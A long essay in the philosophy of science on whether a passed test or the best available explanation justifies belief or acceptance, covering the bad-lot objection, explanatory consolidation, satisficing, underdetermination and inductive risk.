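Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested*, use two ideas from the theory of knowledge to try to say which possibilities people may ignore. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it had it been false, and *safe* if it could not easily have been false. Severity resembles sensitivity. They add that a test has to exclude only the *relevant alternatives*, which they identify using safety, so a test must be able to detect errors that could easily have occurred but need not detect remote ones.

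They imagine a wrestler, Ronda, who wants to know whether she still weighs less than 117 pounds. Her scales show 113. She can check them against a second set, and then put a dumbbell of known weight on both. The scales could still be right about everything except Ronda, but the world would have to be very different for that to be true, so she can ignore that possibility.

This works well for Ronda and for the valve. Cold weather is an easy possibility if people will install the valve outdoors, so the engineer should test it in the cold. She doesn't need to worry about a fault that occurs only when nobody is observing the valve.

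It works less well for fundamental theories, because how remote a possibility is depends on what the world is like, not on what anyone knows. If general relativity is true, it was not a remote possibility even in 1846, whereas if Newton's theory had been true, a world that obeyed Einstein's laws would have been very remote. So even if someone had described general relativity to an astronomer in 1846, she would have needed to know which theory was true to work out whether she could ignore the other.

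Some philosophers say instead that a possibility becomes relevant when people mention it or take it seriously. This standard is easier to apply, but if it were the only one, no unconceived rival would ever be relevant, and scientists could make a theory count as better tested by thinking of fewer rivals to it. Popper's comparison with existing rivals had the same fault.

The philosopher Kent Staley suggests that the relevant possibilities are those compatible with the assumptions of the statistical model. Mayo also uses such models, rather than possible worlds, to say what would have happened if a claim were false. The engineer then has a definite set of possibilities, namely every failure rate between 0 and 1. But she assumed that the chance of failure was the same in every trial and in use, so the set did not include a valve that jams only in the cold.

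## Whether the best available hypothesis is good enough to believe

Mayo's standard justifies few beliefs about what light or gravity fundamentally is. Many philosophers think scientists can believe more, because a theory sometimes explains the evidence much better than any other theory.

In an example from Jonathan Weisberg, you come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables missing. You conclude that a burglar has been there, although you saw nobody, because nothing else would explain the mess as well. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. On the standard account, you first think of hypotheses that would explain the evidence if they were true, then infer the one that explains it best. One explanation may be better than another because it is simpler, covers a wider range of facts or fits better with what you already know.

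The second stage only compares the hypotheses from the first, yet the conclusion is that one of them is true. Lipton (1993) defends this inference in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, but illustrates the worry by comparing it to believing that Jones will win the Olympics when all you know is that he is the fastest miler in Britain. Eliminative inference has a similar weakness, but it at least requires evidence that the known rivals are false, while this inference only requires them to be worse explanations.

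### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen turned this worry into an objection in 1989. Since scientists can choose only among the theories they have, he wrote, "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot" (quoted by Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*). The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of.
2. Believing a hypothesis involves considering it more likely to be true than not.
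3. The best hypothesis in a set cannot be more likely true than not unless the truth is more likely than not to be somewhere in the set.
4. Comparing the hypotheses in a set does not show that the truth is likely to be among them.
5. So the comparison does not by itself justify believing the best one.

Premise 3 is simple arithmetic. If the catch-all has a probability of one half or more, the known hypotheses together have at most one half. The disagreement is over premise 4 and whether scientists have some other reason to think the truth is among the known hypotheses.

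Van Fraassen also went further and argued that our best theory is very improbable. He believed that many theories, perhaps never formulated, explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. Most of them must be false, because they disagree with one another. He knew nothing else that bore on whether our best theory is true, so he thought it was very unlikely to be. Unlike the bad lot objection, this argument assumes that many such theories exist, which Stanford's historical cases do not establish.

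Van Fraassen has to answer the objection too. He thinks science should aim only for empirically adequate theories, but as Lipton points out, scientists may not have thought of one of those either. Iranzo replies that many theories can be empirically adequate while only one is true. That should make scientists more likely to have thought of an empirically adequate theory, but it does not guarantee that they have.

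Lipton thinks science would lose too much if it only compared hypotheses with each other. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug.

### Could good judges of theories be bad at inventing them?

Lipton's main reply is that nobody can judge theories reliably without also being fairly good at thinking of true ones. Scientists judge a new theory with the help of theories they already accept, which tell them how their instruments work, how to describe the data and which ideas are plausible. He argues roughly as follows:

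1. Scientists rank theories reliably.
2. They could not do so unless their background theories were mostly close to the truth.
3. Scientists arrived at those background theories in the same way, by thinking of several and ranking them.
4. So scientists often think of theories that are close to the truth.

If this is right, van Fraassen cannot grant that scientists are good at ranking theories and also say that they have no reason to trust their sets of hypotheses.

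Wray (2008), in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti-realism*, answers that the inconsistency disappears once we understand what van Fraassen's side means by "reliable". Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, distinguishes two meanings. A reliable scientist might be one who ranks theories by how well her evidence supports them, or by how close they are to the truth. Early in the twentieth century, for example, geologists arguably had better evidence for fixed continents than for Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift, so they ranked the two theories correctly by the evidence even though Wegener's was closer to the truth.

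Van Fraassen can agree that scientists follow their evidence, but they could do so even if their background theories were false. They would need true background theories to rank hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and van Fraassen never granted that they can rank them this way. Wray and Kareem Khalifa add that he does not regard simplicity or explanatory range as signs of truth.

The distinction defeats Lipton's argument, and one of his own examples helps show why. He imagines two isolated communities that are equally good at ranking theories. One has been lucky enough to think of true theories, while the other has thought only of wildly false ones and so will now judge new theories less well. Lipton concludes that reliability depends on the content of the background theories. But if each community has followed its evidence, neither can tell from its rankings alone whether it is the lucky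 one.

Iranzo also objects that scientists usually have only two or three hypotheses to rank, and someone choosing between two at random will be right half the time. One good ranking is therefore little evidence of a true background. Ten good rankings in a row would be much better evidence, since luck would produce them only about once in a thousand tries. But to know that all ten were good, we would need to know which theories were closer to the truth.

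Stathis Psillos also appealed to background knowledge, which he thought narrows the possible explanations to a few good ones. Iranzo objects that this knowledge came from whatever hypotheses earlier scientists happened to consider, so we can also ask whether those hypotheses were good enough to believe. Background knowledge can also count against a fruitful idea. Einstein's proposal that light comes in particles contradicted the wave theory, which physicists then took for granted.

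Mizrahi, in *The Argument from Underconsideration and Relative Realism*, thinks scientists have become better at developing theories, much as chefs improve with practice. Even if the judges of a competition only rank the desserts and the chefs have no special gift, the winning dessert is probably delicious because the chefs have practiced. However, scientists get much slower feedback than chefs. A chef can taste a dessert to find out whether it is delicious, but scientists needed about two centuries to find out that Newton's theory was false.

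### Comparing a theory with its denial

Lipton has another reply, which does not depend on background theories. Scientists don't need a complete list of rivals if they can compare a theory with the claim that it is false, since one of the two must be true.

The claim that a theory is false usually explains nothing. "No burglar did this" does not explain why the lock is broken. If we compared it with the burglar hypothesis as an explanation, the burglar hypothesis would automatically rank higher, as would any other hypothesis that explained the lock. Lipton suggests making the comparison indirectly. If a more specific theory, such as that a burglar came at three o'clock, ranks above "no burglar did this", then the plain burglar hypothesis must too, because it follows from the specific one. But as Dellsén says, comparing the more specific theory with the denial is no easier.

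Dellsén argues that Wray and Khalifa both misread Lipton's argument. Wray took it to show only that some consequence of a theory is true, not the theory in all its details. Khalifa thought it would make scientists contradict themselves. He reasoned that if finding a better rival makes a theory less likely than its denial, finding a worse rival should make it more likely than its denial. Lipton is not committed to the second step. For example, finding a murder suspect less suspicious than the butler does not make the butler more likely to be guilty than everyone else put together.

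Lipton's idea works better for narrow claims, such as the engineer's claim about her valve's failure rate, because their denials also have definite consequences.

### Is the objection unfair to the inference?

Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, thinks van Fraassen blames a form of inference for faults in its inputs. The form "If p then q; p; so q" can lead to false conclusions when its premises are false, but logicians don't count this against it. Schupbach argues that we should likewise judge inference to the best explanation on the assumption that the set of hypotheses includes a true one. If a set with no true hypothesis were enough to refute this form of inference, false premises would be enough to refute every other form.

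Dellsén answers that the hypotheses in the set are not premises. Suppose you hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and your cheese disappears. You have considered only three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, you are hallucinating and losing your memory, or the cheese has come to life. If you infer that it is a prank, your premises are that you observed these things and that a prank explains them best among the hypotheses you have considered. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is improbable because you probably have a mouse. By contrast, in an argument of the form "If p then q; p; so q", true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

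Dellsén adds that the assumption Schupbach wants would make some terrible inferences look good. Suppose that someone has proposed ten hypotheses and scientists have refuted the first nine. If we assume that at least one of the ten is true, the tenth must be. But after nine failures, we have little reason to trust that person's tenth hypothesis.

Schupbach suggests that people who infer the best explanation may already be assuming that one of the hypotheses they are considering is true. The inference is much stronger with that assumption as an explicit premise. But van Fraassen objected that scientists need a reason to believe this premise, and including it in the inference doesn't give them one.

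### Waiting until the best is likely to stay the best

Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, thinks people go wrong by drawing the inference too early. He imagines waking up to find a mess in the kitchen he shares with two roommates. He is on bad terms with one of them and immediately blames that one, too angry to consider that the other could have done it. His explanation is plausible and the best he has thought of, but he isn't justified in believing it. Requiring him to consider seven hypotheses first wouldn't help, since an angry person might think of seven and still overlook the other roommate.

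His first amendment is that we must be justified in believing that H is the best of the *easily available* explanations. These include explanations we would think of if we calmed down, could find in a textbook, or could get by asking a physicist friend.

This resolves the kitchen case, but not harder ones. Suppose that people know little about the world's wildlife, and someone searches a large forest for Bigfoot. He looks by day and night, in summer and winter, and leaves hidden cameras, but finds nothing. The best easily available explanation is that Bigfoot does not live there. But the forest keeps surprising him. It might contain animals that can flee faster than any he knows of, or its habitable part might be much larger than he thinks. Davey says the searcher should not yet believe that there is no Bigfoot in the forest.

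He therefore adds a second requirement, that we be justified in believing H would *remain* the best easily available explanation if scientific inquiry continued freely, whatever new explanations people came up with.

Bad lots cannot refute this version of the rule, but only because anyone who meets the second requirement already has an answer to the problem of unconceived alternatives. The difficulty is now in meeting that requirement. Davey thinks people sometimes can, for instance when a hypothesis has survived severe tests. He says that the success of Newton's law of gravitation in explaining the planets' orbits, including the prediction of Neptune, makes it extremely unlikely that any rival does as well. But general relativity explains Neptune's orbit as well as Newton's law does, and Mercury's better. Davey replies that Newton's explanation is still correct, because it follows from Einstein's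 theory in certain limits. This reply defends Newton's law as an approximation, but not the claim that a force pulls the planets towards the Sun.

The second requirement also has an odd consequence. If an asteroid destroyed the forest, nobody could collect further evidence there, so "no Bigfoot" would be more likely to remain the best explanation. Davey accepts that this would make it easier to be justified in believing that there is no Bigfoot. He says a dictator's ban on research would not have the same effect, because inquiry would not then be free. But losing the chance to check a hypothesis is not evidence for it, whether an asteroid or a dictator is responsible, because a false hypothesis can remain the best explanation when nobody can find out that it is false.

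Davey himself also worries that evidence strong enough to show that H will remain the best explanation may already be strong enough to show that H is true. The inference to the best explanation would then add nothing. He leaves this question open.

### Setting a minimum standard

Another common proposal is that the best explanation must also be good enough. Alan Musgrave required in 1988 that it be "satisfactory", and Lipton suggested that a more accurate name would be "Inference to the Best Explanation if the Best is Sufficiently Good". Neither explained how good an explanation must be to meet this requirement.

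Dellsén argues in *Explanatory Consolidation* that the obvious interpretation of "good enough", a threshold, would not work. Under this interpretation, we would judge how simple the best hypothesis is, how much it explains and so on, combine these into an overall level of quality, and believe the hypothesis only if it reached a certain level.

First, there is no absolute scale for virtues such as simplicity. It is fairly easy to see that a Sun-centred model of the planets is simpler than an Earth-centred one, but much harder to say how simple it is in itself. With an absolute scale, we could determine whether the Sun-centred model is simpler than the law of supply and demand. Even if such a scale existed, scientists would have to be able to use it and then combine simplicity with the other virtues. Dellsén knows of nobody who has tried to define an absolute measure even of simplicity in the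 sense of assuming fewer things. So scientists could not tell when a hypothesis had become good enough to believe.

It is also unclear how high the threshold for believing a hypothesis should be. If it is so high that any hypothesis above it must be better than every possible rival, there is no point in comparing the hypotheses we have. If it is lower, a hypothesis can pass it and still be worse than one nobody has thought of, which is what the threshold was supposed to guard against.

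Iranzo thinks justification depends on how well an explanation meets standards such as simplicity and range, not on how it compares with other explanations. But he still has to show that an explanation that meets these standards is unlikely to have a better unconceived rival.

A rough minimum standard can still be useful. It would stop someone from blaming a prankster for the missing cheese. It may also be a sensible way to choose a hypothesis to act on, which is different from believing it.

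### The slow acceptance of the wave theory

Dellsén bases his own proposal on the history of the wave theory of light. Between 1815 and 1818, Fresnel used the theory to explain in detail how light seems to bend around the edges of objects, which is called diffraction. The theory also predicted a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow. Arago found the spot, which the emission theory could not explain. In the version of the wave theory that physicists came to accept, light waves are *transverse*, meaning that they vibrate at right angles to the light's direction of travel.

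By 1819 Fresnel's wave theory was clearly the best available explanation, and it had passed a surprising test. On the two-stage account, physicists should then have believed it, but several in Britain did not. David Brewster, a leading expert on optics, admitted that it was better than the emission theory but would use it "only as a temporary auxiliary". He complained, for example, that no theory of the time explained why nitric acid gas absorbs light of some wavelengths and not others. In 1837 William Whewell described the wave theory as an established truth, and Brewster called this "wholly unfounded". By then many influential physicists had accepted the theory, and by the early 1840s nearly all of them had.

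Dellsén uses this delay as a further argument against a threshold. Physicists had firmly accepted Newton's emission theory, so they must have thought it was above the threshold. They agreed that Fresnel's theory was better, so that theory must have been above the threshold too, and they should have accepted it at once.

This argument is weaker than Dellsén's others. How well a theory explains the evidence depends on what the evidence is, and new discoveries could have pushed Newton's theory below the threshold for belief by the time Fresnel's overtook it. Brewster's complaint about absorption fits the idea that he thought both theories fell short. Dellsén says that in that case Brewster should have rejected the wave theory outright, but someone can decline to believe a theory and still find it useful.

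Dellsén thinks Fresnel's success made physicists wonder what other theories they had missed. If a theory nobody had thought of could overtake Newton's, another might overtake Fresnel's. That worry would have been reasonable, but Brewster's complaint about absorption concerned a gap in Fresnel's theory itself. His hesitation shows that being the best available explanation was not enough for him, but it is less clear that he was worried about unconceived alternatives.

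### Explanatory consolidation

On Dellsén's account, scientists first think of several hypotheses, then adopt the best one as a working hypothesis. They should believe it only after a third stage, *explanatory consolidation*, in which they gradually gain reasons to think that no better explanation is possible.

This stage begins with the fact that H explains the evidence better than any available rival. There are two possible reasons for this:

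- **Optimistic explanation:** H is the best explanation that anyone could formulate.
- **Pessimistic explanation:** A better explanation is possible, but nobody has formulated it.

Scientists choose between these two explanations as they choose between ordinary hypotheses, by asking which is better. Exactly one of the two must be true, so they cannot be a "bad lot", a set of options that are all false. The pessimistic explanation is the better one at first, but two kinds of information can change that.

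Two kinds of evidence can support believing the best available hypothesis, H. The first is new evidence that H explains better than its known rivals do. A better explanation than H would have to account for this evidence too, so it becomes less plausible that one exists. After the eclipse expeditions of 1919, for example, a rival to general relativity also had to explain the bending of starlight. The second is a record of failed attempts to find something better. As in the no-alternatives argument, each failure slightly favours the optimistic explanation, which is that no better hypothesis exists. When the evidence decisively favours that explanation, H is good enough to believe.

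Scientists don't always have both kinds of information. Supporters of string theory, for example, have to rely almost entirely on failed searches for alternatives. By contrast, several philosophers think Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, came close to proving the atomic theory of matter. If they are right, scientists hardly needed to search for alternatives. The burglary hypothesis needs no consolidation, because it is obvious from the start that nothing else would explain the mess as well.

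Dellsén's account requires much more for belief than a single passed test. The bright spot gave physicists a reason to prefer Fresnel's theory to Newton's, but on this account they also needed further evidence and repeated failures to find a better theory before believing it. Twenty years without a rival would give them very little reason to believe the theory if nobody had looked for one.

Consolidation is more realistic than a threshold, because scientists only have to compare two explanations. But Dellsén does not say how to tell when one of them is *decisively* ahead. That depends partly on how sensitive the search for a better theory was, which is as hard to estimate here as in the earlier calculations.

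New evidence may also count for less than Dellsén suggests, because a theory that replaces H usually explains most of what H explained. New evidence is most useful when a possible successor to H would probably have predicted a different result.

### When several explanations are plausible

Consolidation deals with explanations that nobody has formulated, but known rivals can also be a problem. Arguably, the best explanation of the origin of life is that it began with self-replicating RNA molecules. Several other explanations are plausible, so biologists have not concluded that this one is true. Dellsén suggests believing only what the most plausible explanations have in common. According to the RNA hypothesis and three of its rivals, life began with some kind of nucleic acid, the family of molecules that includes RNA and DNA. Scientists could then consolidate these four hypotheses as a group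 by gaining reasons to think that no explanation outside the group is better than those in it.

Even the best possible explanation may be false, since the truth might be complicated and explain things less neatly. Suppose it is 80 percent likely that H is the best possible explanation, and that such explanations are true 70 percent of the time. The probability that H is both the best possible explanation and true is then 56 percent. Dellsén responds that scientists could conclude only that H is more likely to be true than any other explanation, or they could accept the risk, since no inference of this kind is certain. The first response would not help the doctor with the risky drug, who needs to know how likely the drug is to work.

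The wave theory shows how large the remaining risk can be. It had won over nearly all physicists after more than twenty years of further work, but only part of it lasted. Dellsén points out that a modified form of Fresnel's theory survives. Light waves are still transverse in Maxwell's theory, but the mechanical ether is gone. Physicists could have tried to consolidate the two claims separately, by asking whether a better theory might keep the transverse waves and drop the ether, but this was not an obvious question when every wave they knew of travelled through some material.

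## Accepting a hypothesis when a rival predicts the same result

A lens maker in 1840 could base his calculations on either the wave theory or the emission theory of light without believing it. Both theories implied the same law of refraction, and he only needed to know how far glass would bend the light, so he did not have to decide whether there was an ether.

Bas van Fraassen made this kind of attitude central to his philosophy of science. On his view, scientists who accept a theory commit to using it to predict and explain, but they need only believe that it is empirically adequate, or right about everything observable. But he never defined acceptance, and several critics argued that it is the same as belief. If believing something just means being disposed to act in certain ways, a physicist who relies on a theory in all her work already believes it.

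The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined believing something as being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it as adopting a policy of taking it as given when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Dellsén's *Reconstructed Empiricism* illustrates the difference with a defence lawyer who feels sure that her client is guilty but treats him as innocent in her legal work. She can decide to accept that he is innocent, but it would be hard, and perhaps impossible, for her to decide to believe it.

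Dellsén points out that these definitions also raise a problem for van Fraassen, because they let someone accept a theory without believing that it is empirically adequate. A biologist might use the theory of natural selection every day even though her religious convictions stop her from believing any of it, including its claims about what people can observe. Dellsén therefore turns van Fraassen's description into the rule that scientists *should* accept a theory only if the evidence supports its empirical adequacy. The rule concerns *full* acceptance, which means relying on the theory for every scientific purpose to which it applies. Acceptance can also be *partial*, as when someone takes Newton's mechanics as given for some calculations and not for others. Dellsén allows that full acceptance may be fairly rare.

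So a hypothesis can be good enough to accept for some purpose without being good enough to believe. It is less obvious that passing a test makes it good enough to accept, especially if a rival would have passed the same test.

### Two kinds of satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for ending a search by accepting the first option that meets a set standard, instead of looking for the best one. For example, someone selling a house might decide on a price and take the first offer that reaches it. A better offer might come later, but the seller doesn't know whether it will, and waiting has costs.

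The philosopher Michael Slote used "satisficing" differently in the 1980s. He argued that people may sometimes choose a good enough option even when they know a better one is available. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, shows that many supposed examples of this involve a competing consideration. A person might favour her family over a greater benefit to strangers, or refuse to violate someone's rights. If a genie offers her any level of well-being she likes, there is no best choice, so she has to stop somewhere. Tucker reserves "satisficing" for aiming at the good enough purely for its own sake, with no competing consideration. He finds no successful argument that this is ever appropriate, though he thinks the main objections to it fail.

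Simon's sense matters most for a passed test. Slote's cases require people to know what their options are and how they rank, but scientists don't know all the hypotheses that might account for a result. They have to decide whether to stop looking for rivals and for tests that would eliminate them. Engineers sometimes knowingly use a worse theory, as when they design a bridge with Newton's mechanics instead of general relativity, but they do this to save effort. The example therefore doesn't show that a worse theory is acceptable when there is no competing consideration.

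Pils (2022), in *A Satisficing Theory of Epistemic Justification*, applies Slote's idea to belief. On this theory, a method of forming beliefs is justified if it does well enough at producing true beliefs and avoiding false ones, and a belief is justified if it follows such a method. Pils imagines a shopper who wants to know whether there are eggs in her fridge. She has four methods:

| Method | Reliability |
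|---|---|
| Rely on her memory of yesterday | 0.9 |
| Read the shopping list she wrote yesterday | 0.95 |
| Telephone her daughter, who can look | 0.99 |
| Go home and check thoroughly | 0.999 |

Pils thinks she should at least read the list, because it takes so little effort. She may also telephone, but going home would be excessive. If she were cooking for important guests, the list would no longer be good enough. The standard also depends on what people can do. Someone whose lists were only 0.9 reliable, and who could do better only by telephoning, might be justified in relying on a list.

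Pils gives the example of Henri Poincaré, who came close to Einstein's special theory of relativity but held that experiments could not refute Euclid's geometry. Einstein thought they could, and this helped him reach general relativity. Pils says it would be too harsh to call Poincaré's method unjustified just because Einstein's did better.

This seems fair to Poincaré, but the theory is hard to apply to a passed test. The shopper knows how reliable her methods are, but scientists who believe whatever passes a certain test don't know how reliable that method is. Its reliability depends on how often false hypotheses pass, including ones nobody has formulated.

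### The tie argument

Suppose we say that a hypothesis is good enough if it has passed a suitable test. The obvious objection is that a rival may have passed the same test:

1. People may accept any hypothesis that meets the standard.
2. A hypothesis meets the standard if it passes test T.
3. H has passed T.
4. R is incompatible with H but predicts the same result, so it has passed T too.
5. So people may accept H, and they may accept R.

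The conclusion is not quite a contradiction, because the rule might permit people to accept either H or R but not both, just as a seller may take either of two offers but not both. Pils gives this kind of answer to the objection that two good-enough methods can give contradictory instructions, saying that a person has to choose one method at a time.

Pils considers the objection that nothing would then stop someone from believing H on weekdays and R at weekends. He replies that people can have practical reasons for their choice of method. The shopper can reasonably read the list on a busy day and telephone on a quiet one. Once she has telephoned, however, she can't go back to trusting the list, since she would gain nothing by ignoring the better evidence. Pils also says that even if people have some freedom about what to believe outright, their degrees of belief should still follow the evidence.

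None of this explains why someone believes H and not R, because both passed the same test and there was no choice between a quick method and a careful one. If the evidence supports H and R equally and people's degrees of belief follow the evidence, they should consider the two equally likely. Since H and R are incompatible, neither can then have a probability above one half. So if believing a hypothesis involves considering it more likely than not, nobody should believe either of them.

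The tie argument therefore refutes the view that passing a test is always enough for belief, but it is weaker against the view that passing is enough for acceptance. An engineer can treat water as a continuous fluid when calculating its flow through a pipe, and as a collection of molecules when calculating how quickly a dye spreads through it. She can't use both assumptions in the same calculation without risking a contradiction, but sometimes it makes no difference which one she uses. It is then harmless to choose by tossing a coin. Believing H because of a coin toss would be irrational, because the toss has nothing to do with whether H is true.

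When rival hypotheses predict the same result, people can respond in four main ways. They can accept only what the rivals have in common, find another reason to prefer one, use either one where the rivals agree, or run another test.

### Accepting only what the rivals share

If H and R are empirically equivalent, either both are empirically adequate or neither is. People can therefore accept that H is right about everything observable without rejecting R. For example, van Fraassen describes two empirically equivalent versions of Newton's physics, one in which the universe is at rest and one in which it is drifting.

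Most serious rivals to H differ from it in some of their predictions. The wave theory and the emission theory both predicted refraction, but they predicted different speeds for light in water, so at most one of them could be empirically adequate. The unconceived alternatives that Stanford describes also make different predictions about things that nobody has yet observed. Believing that H is empirically adequate therefore means believing that every one of these rivals makes some false prediction about what can be observed.

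Van Fraassen knows this is a risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is the smallest risk that lets scientists take full advantage of their theories, and smaller than the risk of believing them true. Someone even more cautious could believe only that a theory is right about what people have observed so far. All the rivals that fit the data are right about that too, but this belief doesn't help with predictions. Dellsén uses this to explain why the line between the observable and the unobservable matters. Scientists who fully accept a theory will rely on all its predictions about what they might observe, so they need evidence that those predictions are right.

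Stanford's *instrumentalism* is more selective. He would withhold belief only from theories about remote parts of nature, and he would still use them. He compares this to navigators' use of the theory that the Earth stands still at the centre of the heavens. They think in terms of the theory because that is easier than working from a list of its observable consequences, and nobody supposes they believe it. Stanford holds that instrumentalists differ from realists in practice only in being more willing to look for new theories.

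In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff objects that it is very hard to be an instrumentalist about the right theories. Stanford wants scientists to have high confidence in a theory's consequences for matters they can describe independently of the theories he distrusts, so they must know which theories those are. They can't go by whether the list of possible theories looks complete, because earlier scientists' lists also looked complete to them. It is also unclear how widely the historical evidence applies. If nineteenth-century biologists missed alternatives in the study of heredity, does that count against modern genetics, a very different theory, or against chemistry?

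Even a logically complete list of hypotheses may be of little use. Ruhmkorff's example is the origin of modern humans, who must have evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all. But as genetic data accumulated, scientists began comparing much more detailed theories about how much each archaic population had contributed. "In both" covered many of these theories and did not make the definite predictions scientists needed.

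These are serious problems for anyone who wants to divide the whole of science into theories to believe and theories merely to use. They matter less to someone with a particular job. The lens maker needed the law of refraction, which both theories implied and which he could check on his own glass, so he could do his work without a general policy on whether to believe theories about remote parts of nature.

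### Breaking the tie

Laudan and Leplin claim that hypotheses that make the same predictions need not be equally well supported, which offers one way to choose between them. If a general theory implies two hypotheses, strong evidence for one supports the general theory, which in turn supports the other. Tulodziecki gives their example of Brownian motion. Laudan and Leplin say that it supported the atomic theory of matter indirectly, though it was not a consequence of that theory, because it was evidence for statistical mechanics, a wider theory to which the atomic theory belonged.

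They also argued that a true prediction may provide no support. If someone with a cold drinks coffee for several days and recovers, the recovery is what we would expect if coffee cured colds, but it is hardly evidence that it does.

Samir Okasha objected that the argument about indirect support relies on incompatible principles of confirmation. These would be that evidence for a hypothesis also supports any theory that implies it, and that evidence for a theory supports everything the theory implies. Together they would let the sighting of Neptune support the "theory" that Neptune exists and coffee cures colds, and therefore the claim that coffee cures colds. Laudan and Leplin need a way to distinguish a theory that connects its parts from one that merely lists them. Statistical mechanics does connect its parts, so their example is still plausible, but they have not given a general rule for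 choosing between rivals that predict the same result.

John Earman made the related complaint that nobody can say how serious underdetermination is without first saying what method scientists use to draw conclusions from evidence, which Laudan and Leplin don't do. He considered a Bayesian method the most promising and showed that it can run into trouble with hypotheses about unobservable things, for reasons that do not amount to scepticism about everything. He also gave two examples of ties from physics. Newton's theory can describe gravity as a force or as a curvature of spacetime, with the same predictions. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart. Earman worried that there are many more examples and that we only lack the imagination to find them, though he admitted that he had not shown how common they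 are.

Scientists might instead prefer the simpler theory, or the one that explains more. Tulodziecki thinks this sometimes works but often fails in real disputes, because theories that scientists take seriously tend to have some of these virtues already. For example, geologists disagreed for much of the twentieth century about whether the continents had moved. The theory that they had moved explained the similar fossils and rocks on distant continents, and the magnetism preserved in old rocks. But for a long time it lacked a plausible mechanism, and its opponents thought it conflicted with what they knew about earthquakes and glaciers. Each theory fitted some parts of the rest of science well and others badly, and geologists had no agreed way to decide which parts mattered more.

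Whether simplicity is evidence of truth matters less for acceptance than for belief. Van Fraassen regards such virtues as reasons to use a theory, not to believe it. If H and R are equally probable but H makes the calculations much easier, that is a good reason to accept H for those calculations, though it doesn't make H more probable.

None of these methods can decide between H and an unconceived rival that predicts the same result, because nobody can judge whether the rival is simpler than H, or which other theories support it, until someone has thought of it.

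### Accepting a hypothesis for one purpose

People can also accept H for a purpose where H and R predict the same results. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue that acceptance is always for some purpose, and that a theory doesn't have to be even roughly empirically adequate to be useful. They compare accepting a theory to buying a knife to cut bread. A Swiss Army knife does many more things than a bread knife, but it costs more and cuts bread less well.

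The economist Milton Friedman pointed out that one can correctly predict which way a tree's leaves will face by assuming, falsely, that they deliberately chase the sun. The econometrician David Hendry recommends some forecasting models that aren't meant to represent what causes the economy to change. Where those causes change often and unpredictably, the models catch up quickly after each change, though they also make very inaccurate predictions about things that the forecaster isn't interested in. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright mention models of the business cycle that assume all consumers are identical and therefore imply that people never trade with each other. That result would be disastrous in a study of trade, but the models may still help to explain changes in total consumption.

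They also find it strange that philosophers first restrict the choice to theories that might be true, then pick one of many rivals with equal claims to truth because it is simple or convenient. They ask why, if convenience decides the matter, philosophers don't consider every theory that would work.

This conflicts less with Dellsén's rule than it may seem. Someone who accepts a theory for every scientific purpose relies on all its predictions, and so needs evidence that they are all correct, whereas accepting it for one purpose means relying on only a few of them.

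Under the standard Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright propose, a theory must be right enough about the facts that matter for the job. They admit that this is trivial. The hard part is knowing that a theory meets the standard when it may be wrong about almost everything else. They suggest relying on frequent past success, or on enough understanding of the situation to see why the theory should work.

We can often check whether *known* rivals agree. The two theories of light agreed about lenses, so the lens maker could safely use either. But they predicted very different times for a flash of light to cross a tank of water.

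Nobody can check in this way whether an unconceived rival agrees with H. But any serious rival has to account for the existing evidence, including the tests H has passed, so it will usually agree with H about cases very similar to those tests. Maxwell's theory, for example, gave the lens maker the same law of refraction as the older theories had. So H is fairly safe to use under conditions where people have tested it severely, and riskier elsewhere. However, people can misjudge which cases are similar, like the engineer who tested her valves only at room temperature.

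### Testing further and the cost of a mistake

When H and R disagree about something that matters, the natural response is to test the point in dispute, as Foucault did for the speed of light. But a test takes time and money, may be impossible with present instruments, and people sometimes have to act before they have the result. Simon's question about when to stop searching therefore arises again.

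Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that whether to accept a hypothesis depends partly on ethics. Since evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and this will "depend on how serious a mistake would be". In a passage that Wavell quotes, Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He argues that we should demand much more evidence about the drug. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas, quoted in *Inductive Risk*, says that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

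A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.7 and its only rival, R, has 0.3. Acting on H when R is true would cost L. A further test would cost 5 and would show for certain which hypothesis is true, after which people could act on the right one without loss. Then

> expected loss from acting on H now = 0.3 × L
>
> expected loss from testing first = 5.

If L is 10, acting now has an expected loss of 3, so it is better to accept H and skip the test. If L is 1,000, the expected loss is 300 and the test is well worth doing. Testing and skipping the test are equally good when L is about 17. With L at 1,000, skipping it is better only if the probability of R is below 0.005.

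The evidence for H and its probability are the same in both cases, and only the decision to act on H changes. This makes sense if accepting H means adopting a policy, but it would be odd if accepting H meant feeling that it is true, since a hypothesis doesn't become less likely because a mistake would have worse consequences.

The calculation also covers exact ties. If H and R each have a probability of 0.5 and the loss from a mistake is only 4, the expected loss is 2 whichever one people act on. They can act on either and save the cost of the test.

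Some philosophers reply to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to other people. In the example, a scientist would announce that H has a probability of 0.7, and the people who will bear the loss would decide whether to pay for the test. This division of labour is often sensible, but it does not remove inductive risk from science. To arrive at 0.7, the scientist would have to accept that her instruments were working and that her assumptions were close enough to the truth. She could always check these further, and at some point she would have to decide to stop.

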